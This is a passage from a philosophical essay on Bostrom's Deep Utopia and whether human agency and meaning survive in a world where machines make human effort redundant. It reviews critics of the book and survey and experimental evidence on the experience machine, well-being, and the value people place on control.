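The societies in those stories still have uses for people. The World State relies on Epsilons for drudgery, and the Culture sends Gurgeh to bring down an empire. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a world with no such uses. He is a philosopher known for warning about superintelligent machines, but here he supposes that people build them safely and use them well. He calls the result a post-instrumental world, where no practical purpose requires human effort. People there can also reshape their own bodies and minds. Bostrom asks what they would do all day and whether any of it would be worth doing.

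The book is written as a week of lectures by an older, fictional Bostrom, and a dean cuts off the last one before he explains the meaning of life. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Bostrom said he expects that somebody will eventually have to decide what kind of future people want, and he hopes to get them thinking in the right frame of mind. He said he isn't defending a thesis or trying to sell utopia.

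### When leisure loses its point as well

Bostrom calls the milder case, a world without paid work, "shallow redundancy", as Hammerton (2024) explains in *Deep Utopia*, a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Machines do every job better and more cheaply, but people still have plenty to do for themselves. Bostrom thinks a society could cope by teaching people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. According to another review, *Book review*, he points out that children and retired people already live without jobs, and nobody regards that as failure.

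Some people would still want more than they had. Two billionaires can't both own the world's largest yacht, however rich they become. But Bostrom told Greenberg that such desires wouldn't make people return to work, because nobody would pay for their labour. A few jobs might survive because customers insist on a human, and Bostrom suggests priests, prostitutes and politicians in Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025).

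"Deep redundancy" also removes the point of unpaid activities. A retired woman, for example, might swim to keep her heart healthy, study Italian to talk to her son-in-law's family, and look after her grandson on Fridays. She has no job to lose, but deep redundancy would remove her practical reasons for doing these things.

A woman who swims to stay fit would first lose her reason for swimming. Tiny machines could condition her body while she sleeps, so she would be just as fit if she stayed in bed. She could still swim because she likes the water, but on a cold morning she could no longer motivate herself with the thought that it is good for her.

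Learning Italian would take longer to become pointless. Bostrom explained to Bi that a machine would have to read how her synapses are configured and work out what they encode. It would then have to find a set of changes that added Italian without damaging her memories or altering her personality, and physically make them. He thinks only a mature superintelligence could do this, and that until then the best way to learn is by reading, thinking and talking. After that, she could acquire overnight anything a year of evening classes would teach her.

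Unlike her swimming, looking after her grandson affects another person. Suppose a machine carer is more patient than she is, teaches him better, and even has whatever flaws are good for a child to encounter. According to Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Bostrom concludes that "D.I.Y. parenting" would then always do some harm, so the boy would be worse off for spending Fridays with her. Chace, another reviewer, reports the book's further point that raising children could fill only a small part of a very long life.

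Bostrom compares these practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. He wonders whether people would collapse into contented "pleasure blobs" if the needs disappeared. However, his examples remove only instrumental reasons for effort. If Bradford is right that a difficult swim is valuable because it exercises the will, then it is still just as valuable. The examples do show how often people also have a practical reason for activities they say they do for their own sake, and the woman might discover, once hers is gone, that she never much liked swimming.

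### Five defences

Bostrom offers several replies to people who fear that life in such a world would be pointless. The Independent calls them "five rings of defence", and each is for people the earlier ones don't satisfy.

Pleasure is the first item on the list, and Bostrom says it may be the most important. People in such a world could feel far better than anyone does now, and he thinks critics who sneer at this might change their minds if they tried it. For a hedonist, pleasure is enough. But it gives people no agency, since they could feel it while lying still.

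He then adds richness of experience. People could take pleasure in beautiful things, understanding deep truths, or admiring goodness, much as souls contemplate God in some traditional accounts of heaven. With better brains, they could appreciate far more than they can now. An objective list theorist who values knowledge should think this adds to their welfare. They still wouldn't be bringing anything about, since a person can understand a beautiful proof without having proved it.

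Pleasure can also hide a lack of richness. Chace describes how Bostrom uses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who has rewired his brain so that carving furniture legs thrills him, even after he has made hundreds of thousands of them. Peer no longer feels bored, but his life is still boring. A hedonist would say that this doesn't make Peer's life any worse for him.

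The third defence is activity done for its own sake. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, illustrates it with a stereotypical British aristocrat who drinks tea, walks his dog and reads Jane Austen by the fire. A machine can't take the walk for him, because he wants to be out walking. He therefore has some agency, although little in his day is difficult enough to be an achievement.

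People who want something to strive for can adopt an artificial purpose, a goal they set themselves for the sake of pursuing it. Bostrom's example is golf. Suits had already explained that the rules of such games limit how the player may reach her goal, and in this world they must also forbid asking a machine to do it. Artificial purposes restore both agency and achievement, and other people's machines don't seem to spoil them. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* notes that interest in chess has grown since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But people still need today's chess players in other parts of their lives, so the players' enthusiasm doesn't show that games would be enough on their own.

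The golfer still doesn't feel that the ball needed to go into the hole. For people who mind this, Bostrom turns to social and cultural ties. Someone you love might want a present that you made yourself, or a tradition might require you to take part in person. Your effort then serves a purpose that you didn't invent and that no machine can fulfil for you. Only this last defence gives people back both their agency and some way of being useful.

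### How an invented purpose can bind

People who set themselves arbitrary goals can also drop them. Suppose the retired woman decides to swim across a lake and forbids herself a boat or any drug that would make her stronger. These rules determine what counts as success, but they give her no reason to keep going if she is cold and halfway across and has stopped caring whether she succeeds.

In Alexander's version of a promise, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and alters his own brain if he can't otherwise stay sad. The climber then has a serious reason to reach the top, because she will spare him real misery. He agrees to this because giving her a purpose makes him useful too. Alexander finds the scheme gimmicky, and thinks it would be more natural to compete in something your community already cares about, like the World Cup.

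In Bostrom's own version, which doesn't need a threat of misery, Ann cares whether Ben gets what he wants, and Ben wants her to do a certain thing herself. If she sends a machine, Ben doesn't get what he wants, so she has to do it. Greenberg gives the example of a couple who ask a friend to speak at their wedding. They may be disappointed if she has an AI write the speech in a few seconds, even if it is very good. Bostrom adds that Ben could deliberately acquire a wish like this to give Ann a purpose.

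One difficulty with this is that people in Bostrom's world can edit their desires. If Ann is struggling, Ben could delete his wish, and she could stop. How firmly the wish binds her depends on what he would lose by deleting it. If he acquired it only to keep her busy, he would lose only the wish. If he wants her to speak because she is his oldest friend, he might have to care less about her to stop wanting it, and he has good reason not to do that.

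The most convincing examples therefore involve wishes that nobody invented to keep someone occupied. Bostrom says that a tradition wouldn't really continue if people built robots to perform its rituals. Alexander describes a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. She is dead, so she can't release them from her request, and a machine that remembered her wouldn't be a descendant.

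Bostrom also draws on family ties to give a partial answer about parenting. He told Bi that if a robot secretly replaced a parent and nobody could tell, something of value would still be lost, because the relationship between those two people would have ended. The boy might therefore lose something if a machine replaced his grandmother on Fridays, however well it looked after him. But Bostrom's answer doesn't settle how much worse her care can be than the machine's before she ought to let it take over.

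Bostrom expects that people would come to care more about purposes such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these purposes to stars, which are in the sky all day but can't be seen until the sun goes down. Urgent matters such as preventing pain and fighting injustice now take up most of our moral attention, and he thinks it would make sense to give these other purposes more weight once we had dealt with the urgent ones. A sceptic could reply that people would then be treating small things as important because they had nothing better to do. To answer the sceptic, Bostrom would have to show that these purposes matter more than we now suppose, which the comparison with stars doesn't do.

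### Where the critics think it fails

Hammerton enjoyed the book but thinks it leaves out the hard part. Bostrom suggests that rich experiences might make up for a loss of meaning. Judging whether they do requires a way to weigh the different things that make a life good, which Bostrom doesn't provide.

Hammerton considers Bostrom's theory of meaning plausible but makes a similar complaint, that Bostrom doesn't defend it against its rivals. On this theory, a life gets its meaning from a purpose that takes up much of it and points beyond it, and no one has to produce anything. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds instead that a meaningful life has to be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. People whose efforts are redundant can't meet this standard, but Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have better opportunities to do so than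 we have.

Bostrom can reply, as Hammerton expects, that he wasn't trying to write a technical work on value, but this is hard to reconcile with his hope of helping whoever has to choose a future. They would need to decide how much happiness to give up so that people could be of use to one another. A list of possible values isn't enough to settle that question, which is close to the choice between Guided World and Self-run World.

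Alexander doubts that the defences would hold up in a world as advanced as Bostrom's. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows who has hidden talent or which training works best. If a computer could read a lifter's genes, prescribe the perfect training and predict exactly how much she would lift in two years, the favourites would be competing over who missed the fewest sessions. If athletes had artificial bodies, the richest might simply buy the best one. Religion could suffer in the same way. Alexander thinks that if people became clever enough to work out which faith was true, going to church would become a chore, like doing their taxes.

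Part of this seems answerable. A weightlifter who knows in advance how much she will lift still has to lift it, so on Bradford's account her achievement is intact, although she and the crowd have lost the suspense. Athletes could also agree not to consult the computer. In conversation with Bi, Bostrom similarly suggested that ignorance might become scarce and that people could save some mysteries for later, like bottles of a rare champagne. The artificial bodies are a bigger problem, because sports would need rules about which bodies are fair. Alexander predicts that what passed for talent would mostly be skill at arguing over those rules.

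He also complains that none of the book's short stories is set in utopia. After finishing the book, he wasn't sure he could write a story set there whose characters led lives a reader would recognise as happy and meaningful, and he counts this against Bostrom's vision. Bostrom could answer that a good life may not need the trouble that a story does.

Alexander most liked Bostrom's passing mention of zones where utopia doesn't apply. No machine would rescue a climber who fell into a crevasse there, so the danger would be real. But what should happen if she changes her mind and screams for help? She could agree on a safe word beforehand, though Alexander leaves open whether a society should also allow zones without one. He thinks people in a deep utopia would still have to settle such questions through politics, which Bostrom barely discusses.

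The economist Robin Hanson objects to the question itself. He would rather know what far more capable creatures will do than what someone like him might do in their world. He also thinks it quite unlikely that people like us will stay rich, peaceful and in control of such machines for long. Bostrom has a good reply to that, because he isn't making a forecast. Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom takes a playful dive into utopia* quotes him comparing deep utopia to a particle accelerator, which creates extreme conditions to study elementary constituents. He wants to study the constituents of our values, and an unlikely world can serve that purpose.

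Hanson also objects that Bostrom's answers suit people like Bostrom, whom he describes as "leftist academics in rich Western societies". The book says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which have mattered enormously to people in other times. Bostrom could add some of these to his list. Honour fits his last defence well, since people can't earn it by having a machine be brave for them. But someone who wants countless descendants could have machines raise them all, and would still have nothing to do. People in the future may also want things that no one now would think of listing.

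*Book review* criticises Bostrom for saying too little about Eastern traditions that discourage attachment to purpose. Someone who has learned not to need a purpose does not need the five defences. A person could reach this state through years of reflection or by taking a pill. A defender of autonomy may think that only the person who reflected has solved the problem, even though both now feel the same.

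### Danaher's case for games

John Danaher, one of the two writers on the achievement gap, had already proposed building a society around something like artificial purpose. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always appreciate, and that we should hurry to make humans obsolete as workers. By "obsolete" he means only that nobody uses or needs them for work.

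He worries much more about automation in the rest of life. He describes five threats to human flourishing, and a life spent playing games would counter some of them better than others.

| Threat | What people lose | Would games give it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines block human achievement | Achievement | Yes, if the rules keep machines out |
| The world becomes opaque, and people grow superstitious about technology | Understanding of why things happen | Inside a game with clear rules, but not outside it |
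| Technology distracts people and monopolises their attention | Control over what they attend to | Doubtful, because an absorbing game does the same |
| Technology manipulates and dominates people | Autonomy | Only if players can choose their games and leave them |
| People become "moral patients", who passively receive well-being | Agency | While they play, though machines still provide for them |

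Danaher considers two responses. In the first, his cyborg utopia, people merge with technology so that they can keep up with machines and still matter in the real world. He argues for this in detail but then decides against it, because he thinks it carries practical and ethical risks and may be neither feasible nor especially utopian. It also fits badly with his view of work, since people who upgrade themselves to stay economically valuable may keep the jobs he wants them to leave.

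In his virtual utopia, people stop competing with machines and spend their time inventing games and exploring virtual worlds. He prefers this because they could flourish there without having to be better than machines at anything. He acknowledges that this sounds like giving up, but replies that much of ordinary life is already virtual and that much of what happens in virtual worlds is real. For example, two friends who play chess in a simulated room are playing a real game, and one of them really wins. If they know they are in a simulation, they also avoid most of the problems with Nozick's tank, because their opponents are real and their beliefs are true.

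This is a good reply to someone who cares about agency or contact with other people, but it is less helpful to the doctor on the mountain path, who wants her climb to save somebody. Her patient in a virtual world would be either fictional or a player whom the machines could cure without her. Bostrom does offer her something, because a friend outside any game may want her company when he is ill, even if a machine is treating him.

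### Cowen's surfeit of meaning

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) predicts that for a long time people will have the opposite problem, a "surfeit of meaning" that will exhaust them. He makes fun of accounts in which people with nothing to do play the flute or pet a sheep. He expects people to be busy rebuilding every human institution, from think tanks and companies to governments, which he calls the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken.

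He doesn't assume that they will do it well. In Buffalo, New York, he admires the buildings from before 1940 but finds those from after the Second World War horrible, even though a wealthy country built them. He also expects the task to be slow. The United States took forty years to distribute electricity properly. He thinks AI will take less time, but he is sure it will take more than a year or two.

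Meanwhile people may work harder, because an hour spent learning to use AI now can raise their earnings for years. An eighteen-year-old who waits until she is twenty-three will have fallen behind. More leisure will come eventually, but Cowen, who is 64, expects to see it only if AI greatly extends his life. He says economists usually expect people to spread their leisure evenly, but in this case they would work intensely for years and then have little to do for a long time.

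Cowen is describing the transition to the kind of future Bostrom imagines. He allows that the flutes and sheep may arrive "in some very distant future", so he isn't contradicting Bostrom about what life would be like then. But if Cowen is right, the problem of deep redundancy is less urgent, and Hammerton already suspects many readers will think it a low priority.

Cowen also uses "meaning" differently, to refer to high stakes, drama and being in demand, which people can have without much agency. He expects many people to gather data for AI systems or serve as subjects in medical experiments. A woman who takes an experimental drug in a trial may help save thousands of lives, but once she has agreed to take part, she may have little to decide and nothing difficult to do. Bostrom's golfer makes all her own decisions, but her game doesn't help anyone. Someone who has to redesign a failing school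 would both exercise agency and meet a real need.

One of Cowen's predictions is that people will insist on arguing for themselves about where political legitimacy lies, even if AI systems can debate the question better. This might hold even after the institutions are rebuilt, and people might have a good reason to insist. If a government's legitimacy depends partly on its citizens having argued about it and agreed to it, a machine can't do this for them.

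## What people say in surveys about good lives and good societies

Hanson's complaint that Bostrom's answers suit Western academics applies to many of the arguments so far, because philosophers usually test their examples on themselves and a few colleagues. Surveys can show how many other people share their reactions and how much those reactions depend on the question's wording, but not whether the reactions are correct. If nine people in ten think that a deceived woman is worse off than she feels, a hedonist can still say they are wrong, though he then has to explain why so many people make the same mistake.

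### Votes on the experience machine

Nozick expected people to refuse a life in his experience machine, and most students who read his 1974 version do refuse. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students (84%) chose reality after reading that version. But many gave reasons that a hedonist could accept. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused had disregarded part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others thought it would be depressing to come out every two years, or said they had responsibilities to other people.

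In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students whether they would leave an experience machine. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a stranger comes to your door, explains that your brain was plugged into the machine by mistake and that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. Of the students told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to leave. Of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, 13% chose to leave, as did half of those told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

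The Monaco answers are the most surprising, because leaving would give these students reality and presumably more pleasure, yet half of them chose to stay. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds that people may also be averse to risk. However, status quo bias can't explain the difference between the Monaco and prison answers. Either move would have ended the life the students knew, but many more chose to leave for Monaco than for prison, so pleasure evidently mattered to them too.

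De Brigard's groups had only about 24 students each, so one student accounts for about four percentage points. The 13% who left for prison were three people. In another version, he warned students that their real lives were nothing like the ones they had experienced. The share who stayed in the machine rose from 46% to 59%, but that is only about three more students, so it is weak evidence that people are attached to the familiar.

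Weijers tried to write a version of the experience machine thought experiment that avoids status quo bias. A stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, and nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He now has to choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he will forget having chosen. Respondents say which would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and assuming that the machine works perfectly. Of the 77 students who answered, 54.5% chose the machine.

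That is roughly 40 points more support than Nozick's version received. Weijers also tested intermediate versions, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), a set of slides, shows how much each change contributed. Removing irrelevant features while still asking people about their own lives added 16 points. Asking about a stranger added 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality added another 12. Only the last change deals specifically with the status quo, though people are probably also less attached to a stranger's life than to their own. Status quo bias might therefore account for 12 to 24 of the 40 points. It can't explain why nearly half of the students still chose reality for Boris, since he had spent equal time in both.

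Another change of wording bears more directly on agency. In 2011 Weijers told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and just over 60% chose the machine for Boris. In 2012 he told them that people in the machine only felt as if they made such decisions, and 54.5% chose it. A gap of six points between classes in different years could easily be due to chance. If the gap is real, the prospect of Boris's decisions being fake still put few students off the machine.

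### When both lives are equally happy

A student could choose Weijers's machine for Boris without being a hedonist, because Boris would be much happier in it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone might value both pleasure and reality but value pleasure more. He thinks De Brigard's results support this reading, because 87% of the students preferred the machine to prison but only 50% preferred it to Monaco.

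Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that pleasure gave no reason to prefer either choice. Half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences have come from the machine and half from reality, and he will be equally happy and live equally long whichever he chooses. Rowland recruited 81 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 73 of them said that Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

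Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist would want to give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious mistake that undermines the survey. Rowland replies that he asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. He adds that people who thought the lives equal should have split about evenly between the two boxes. This is a fairly good reply, although some people may have thought of their reasons only after they were forced to choose. They may also have chosen reality as a hedge, since it made Boris no less happy.

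The two surveys about Boris give a rough idea of how much happiness people would give up for reality. Nearly everyone wants reality for him when it doesn't reduce his happiness, and about half are willing to give it up when life in the machine is vastly more enjoyable. People in Self-run World give up much less happiness than that. But the surveys don't separate the value of real decisions from the value of real friends, which people in Guided World already have.

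### Relationships and pills

Basil Smith, a philosopher who criticised De Brigard's experiment in 2011, thinks that what looks like status quo bias may be reasonable. Weijers (2019) explains in *There's No Place Like Home* that, on Smith's view, people want to keep particular things they value, including the people they know and the place where they live. A woman who left the machine for Monaco would lose everyone she loved, or at least everyone she thought she loved, so she may have good reason to refuse even if Monaco is real and pleasant.

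Weijers surveyed two groups of Americans to test the importance of relationships. The first group, of 140 people, read a story offering them a permanent place in a machine, with vastly more enjoyable experiences and none of the health problems of ordinary life. They would meet no real people there, only improved versions of the people they liked. In this group, 42% said that they should accept. The second group, of 101 people, read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already moved into machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again. In this group, 68% said that they should accept.

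Weijers infers that reality is only about half as valuable to people once they have lost their existing relationships. But the fall from 58% to 32% in the share who stayed out of the machine shows how many people valued reality enough to stay out, not how much each of them valued it. The second group may also have taken their families' decision as a sign that the machine was a sensible choice. Still, the comparison is a reason to interpret refusals carefully. Someone who turns down the machine to stay with her husband may not care much about making her own decisions.

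In the first group, people who had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept. Stevenson's account would predict this, since they had more to gain. But Weijers says he looked at many possible predictors without correcting for their number, and the link didn't reappear in the second group.

Weijers also imagines that every other human being has vanished, and that a person can either stay in her familiar surroundings or enter a machine that simulates her old relationships, with both lives equally pleasant. He expects people to choose the simulated relationships, and concludes that people matter more to us than reality does. He gives no survey results for this case, so it mainly shows what he would choose himself.

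Smith objects more generally that no survey can test the experience machine, because a respondent filling in a form can't fully enter the state of mind of somebody who really faces the decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this may be an advantage, because people who aren't in the grip of strong feelings may judge more rationally, and philosophers want considered judgements about what is good more than predictions of what people would do. That seems right about Boris, but it is less convincing when the question is about the respondent's own life. De Brigard's students had to imagine both that everyone they knew was unreal and that they still had their old feelings for them, and it is hard to say how well anybody can do that while filling in a questionnaire.

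People may also refuse the experience machine because they object to the machinery. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with less intrusive offers, including a pill that gives pleasant experiences and one that improves a person's overall functioning. According to the encyclopedia, 29% accepted the machine and 53% the experience pill. The encyclopedia's objection is that the pill poses a different problem, because someone who takes it gives up having feelings that suit her situation but still perceives the world as it is.

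This difference makes the pill more useful for studying agency. A woman who takes it still chooses her work, argues with her brother and lives with the results, yet 47% of people turned it down. They can't have refused because it would run their lives for them, unless they expected it to affect their judgement. Some presumably distrust drugs, and others may not want to feel cheerful at a funeral. The same feelings could explain some refusals of the machine, so refusing it doesn't necessarily show that someone wants to run their own life.

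### How philosophers answer

Philosophers are about as reluctant to enter the machine as Weijers's students were. Of the 1,642 philosophers whose answers appear in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, about 77% said they wouldn't enter or leaned that way, 13% said they would or leaned that way, and 10% gave some other answer. In *Editors' thoughts*, the PhilPapers editors wonder whether they should have asked what it is rational to do, rather than what people would do. The difference matters because a philosopher with small children might say she wouldn't enter, while thinking the machine would be best for her if she had only herself to consider.

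In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr presents evidence against the idea that philosophical training makes people better at setting such concerns aside, which would help critics of hedonism if it were true. Philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the case, and were only slightly more consistent than other people. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had failed to imagine the case as described. One philosopher said they couldn't ignore their husband and son. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers may also be biased because they have long read in textbooks that one shouldn't enter the machine.

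### What makes a life go well

*The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, used short stories about ordinary careers to test happiness, getting what one wants and success separately, whereas a vote on the experience machine sets pleasure against everything else at once. In the first study, 1,253 people each read one story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a soccer player. The researchers varied one of the three features of his life, tried to keep the other two fixed, and asked how well his life went for him on a scale from 1 to 7.

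| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How happy Richard was | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| How successful he was | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| How far he had wanted this career | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

Each feature made some difference, so Bronsteen and colleagues conclude that most people are pluralists, who think that several things make a life go well. They also conclude that happiness matters most. Being sad throughout his life, rather than happy, lowered Richard's score by nearly three points, while failure lowered it by 1.3 points and never having wanted his career lowered it by about one.

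Most of the advantage of happiness, however, comes from not being sad. Moving from neutral to high adds 0.9 points for happiness, 0.8 for success and 1.0 for having wanted the career. Hardly anyone is miserable in either Guided World or Self-run World, so these smaller steps are more relevant, and happiness has no clear lead in them. The highest ratings are close to the top of the scale, which may hide some differences. Bronsteen and colleagues suggest that extra happiness may count for less once a person is comfortable, but they didn't design their studies to test this.

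In the second study, 1,128 people read stories in which happiness conflicted with something else. In one, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town and enjoys her days, but has always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she is a famous ballerina in Paris and still wants that life above any other, but feels bad all day. Across all the careers in the study, people rated happy lives with an unfulfilled desire at 5.57 on average, and unhappy lives with a fulfilled one at 3.71. The result was similar when happiness conflicted with success. Happy people who had achieved little scored 5.02, and successful but unhappy people scored 3.89.

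The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether Jenny's happiness in one story is as great as her success in the other. They therefore rely more on a statistical analysis of how happy, successful and satisfied each respondent thought Jenny was. Respondents' views of her happiness predicted their ratings of her life better than their views of her success or satisfaction did. But the ballerina is very unhappy, so a reader could prefer the ballet teacher's life to hers and still accept a somewhat less happy life in exchange for success.

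Success in these stories is also mostly fame and recognition, which differ from achievement in Bradford's sense, since a painter can work hard and skilfully for decades without anybody admiring the results. Nobody manages Richard's or Jenny's life in any version, so the ratings don't show what people would think if somebody did.

An earlier experiment by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron, which Bronsteen and colleagues describe, comes closer to the situation in Guided World. A man feels cheerful and satisfied with his life, but only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. People rated his life before and after they learned of the deception. Their ratings of his happiness, his well-being and how enviable his life was all depended mainly on how he felt. The deception affected whether they thought he was "doing well" or had a "good life" more than whether they thought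 he was happy.

These answers differ from what philosophers say about the same theories. Bronsteen and colleagues report that 53% of philosophers in the 2020 survey accepted objective list theory, 19% accepted desire theory and 13% accepted hedonism. Philosophers may share other people's reactions to Richard and Jenny but reject them after thinking about the theories, or the people who become philosophers may be unusual to begin with. The two surveys also asked different questions, and a philosopher can give happiness more weight than anything else on her list without being a hedonist.

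### A good life and a life that goes well

In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, Kneer and Haybron later found that the phrase "good life" covers more than well-being for most people. They gave 283 native English speakers descriptions of pairs of people who were equally cheerful and satisfied but treated others differently. One pair lives in the American South in the early 1800s. Simon owns a plantation and pays little attention to the cruelty his slaves suffer, while Bernard is a doctor who has cured many people. Both have close families, interesting hobbies and untroubled sleep. Other participants read about a warrior or a businessman whose work harms people in a distant country, each paired with a morally better man.

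The researchers chose wrongs that the wrongdoer's own society accepted, which makes it easier to believe that Simon is untroubled. Earlier experiments had found that people think immoral characters are less happy, but those experiments used crimes such as child abuse, and participants may have assumed that anyone who committed them must be disturbed or distressed.

About three-quarters of participants rated the bad man as exactly as happy as the good one, and about as many said he was doing just as well. Only around a third gave the two men the same rating for leading a good life. The average difference between the men was 0.36 standard deviations for happiness, 0.43 for doing well and 1.02 for the good life. Participants gave the bad men very low marks for character but placed their lives around the middle of the scale, so they didn't take "good life" to mean only a morally good life.

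Kneer and Haybron suggest that people use "good life" for a life that is good overall, counting whatever matters in it. If so, a respondent who says that people have better lives in Self-run World might mean that they have more welfare, or that their lives contain something valuable which does them no good. Both opinions would produce the same survey answer, but only the first is compatible with welfare maximisation. "Doing well" seems a safer phrase for asking about welfare, if people understand it as Kneer and Haybron assume.

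The same method could test opinions about agency. Researchers could describe two equally cheerful investors, one who chose her investments well and one whose advisers secretly fixed her mistakes. If people thought both were doing equally well but only the first was leading a good life, that would suggest they see agency as valuable apart from welfare. If they thought the second was doing worse, they would be treating agency as part of welfare or as a condition for it. The results might not hold outside the English-speaking world, since the linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued that many languages may have no equivalent of "good life".

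### When people choose less happiness

People can also value control over their lives without having a view about what "well-being" means. In 2012 the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones published surveys that asked people which of two options they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. One question compared a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for about seven and a half hours of sleep a night with a job that paid $140,000 but allowed only about six.

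People usually chose the option they expected to make them happier, with systematic exceptions. Among options with similar expected happiness, they tended to prefer those they thought would give them more control over their lives or a greater sense of purpose. Their expected social status and their families' expected happiness also helped explain their choices.

This is better evidence about agency than people's answers about the experience machine, because changing jobs doesn't mean giving up friends or contact with reality. It suggests that people want control for more than the happiness they expect from it. But the choices were hypothetical, and someone who says she would take the job with more control doesn't have to work the longer hours.

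In 2014 Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot tried to measure how much weight people give to many different aspects of life. They asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that offered more of some aspects and less of others. Respondents gave high weight to happiness and life satisfaction, but also to aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom.

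Such weights describe the value of having a little more of something than one has now, so they can't be used to work out what people would accept for giving up nearly all of it. A woman who makes most of her own decisions might trade a little control for a shorter commute but refuse to move to Guided World, however short her commute would be there. The weights may also change as a society becomes happier, since happier people might care more about whatever they still lack.

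These choices all involve trade-offs, so they don't show how much happiness or freedom people would want if they could have as much of both as they liked. In 2018 the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues reported two studies of that question, with 2,392 and 6,239 participants, from 27 countries in all. Participants chose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, intelligence and length of life.

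Many people didn't ask for the maximum. In cultures that the researchers call holistic, which emphasise contradiction, change and context, people chose more moderate levels of all seven goods than people elsewhere. A welfare maximiser could reply that people who ask for moderate happiness don't know what they would be missing. The survey doesn't support the case for Self-run World either, because the same people also asked for less freedom.

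The difference between cultures disappeared when participants described an ideal society rather than an ideal life for themselves. Someone may be content with moderate happiness and freedom for herself without wanting to limit everyone else to the same. Anyone who plans a future by asking people what they want could therefore get different answers depending on whether the question is about their own lives or their ideal society.

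## Experiments in which people pay to keep control or make an effort

Choosing more control in a survey costs nothing, so economists have also designed experiments in which control costs money. A participant can make a decision or do a task herself, or let somebody else do it. If she does it herself when delegating would earn her more, the money she gives up is a rough measure of how much she values control.

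The measure is rough because she may also overrate her own skill, distrust the other person or dislike risk. Economists try to remove these influences and call whatever remains the "intrinsic value" of control, meaning only that expected earnings don't explain it. If she keeps the decision because deciding is fun, economists count that as intrinsic value, whereas a hedonist would say that control is valuable to her only as a means to enjoyment.

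### The price of a decision

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) used a two-part experiment to separate the value of deciding from the value of the outcome. In the first part, a "principal" and an "agent" have a project that can succeed or fail. Whoever is in charge picks one of two versions of the project and chooses an effort level, which is a number equal to the percentage chance of success. That person pays for the effort in points.

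The principal starts in charge. Without knowing what effort the agent has chosen, she names the lowest effort at which she would let him take over. If his effort is at least that high, he takes charge, and otherwise she keeps control. She therefore only has to find the effort level at which she wouldn't mind who was in charge, however hard she expects him to try.

In one of the ten games, the principal earns 220 points if her preferred version succeeds, 190 if the agent's preferred version succeeds, and 100 if the project fails. Suppose she would choose an effort of 60, which costs 36 points. If she stays in charge, she can expect

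0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136 points.

If the agent takes over, picks his own version and chooses an effort of 40, she can expect

0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136 points.

A principal who cares only about her expected earnings should therefore set her minimum at 40. Suppose she sets it at 60 instead. An agent who just meets that minimum would earn her 154 points on average, so she seems to treat 154 points without control as no better than 136 points with it. The 18-point difference looks like the value she puts on being in charge.

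She might have other reasons for setting a high minimum, such as disliking risk or not wanting the agent to bear the cost of effort. To test for these, the second part of the experiment turns her choices into two plain gambles. The first, from staying in charge, gives her a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64. The second, from handing over at her minimum, gives her a 60% chance of 190 and a 40% chance of 100. Each gamble also lists what another participant would get. She sees them in random order among the gambles from her other games, without learning where they came from, and states the sure payment she would find as good as each one. If she now puts a higher value on the second gamble, risk and concern for the other person can't explain why she treated the two as equal before, when the first also came with the right to decide.

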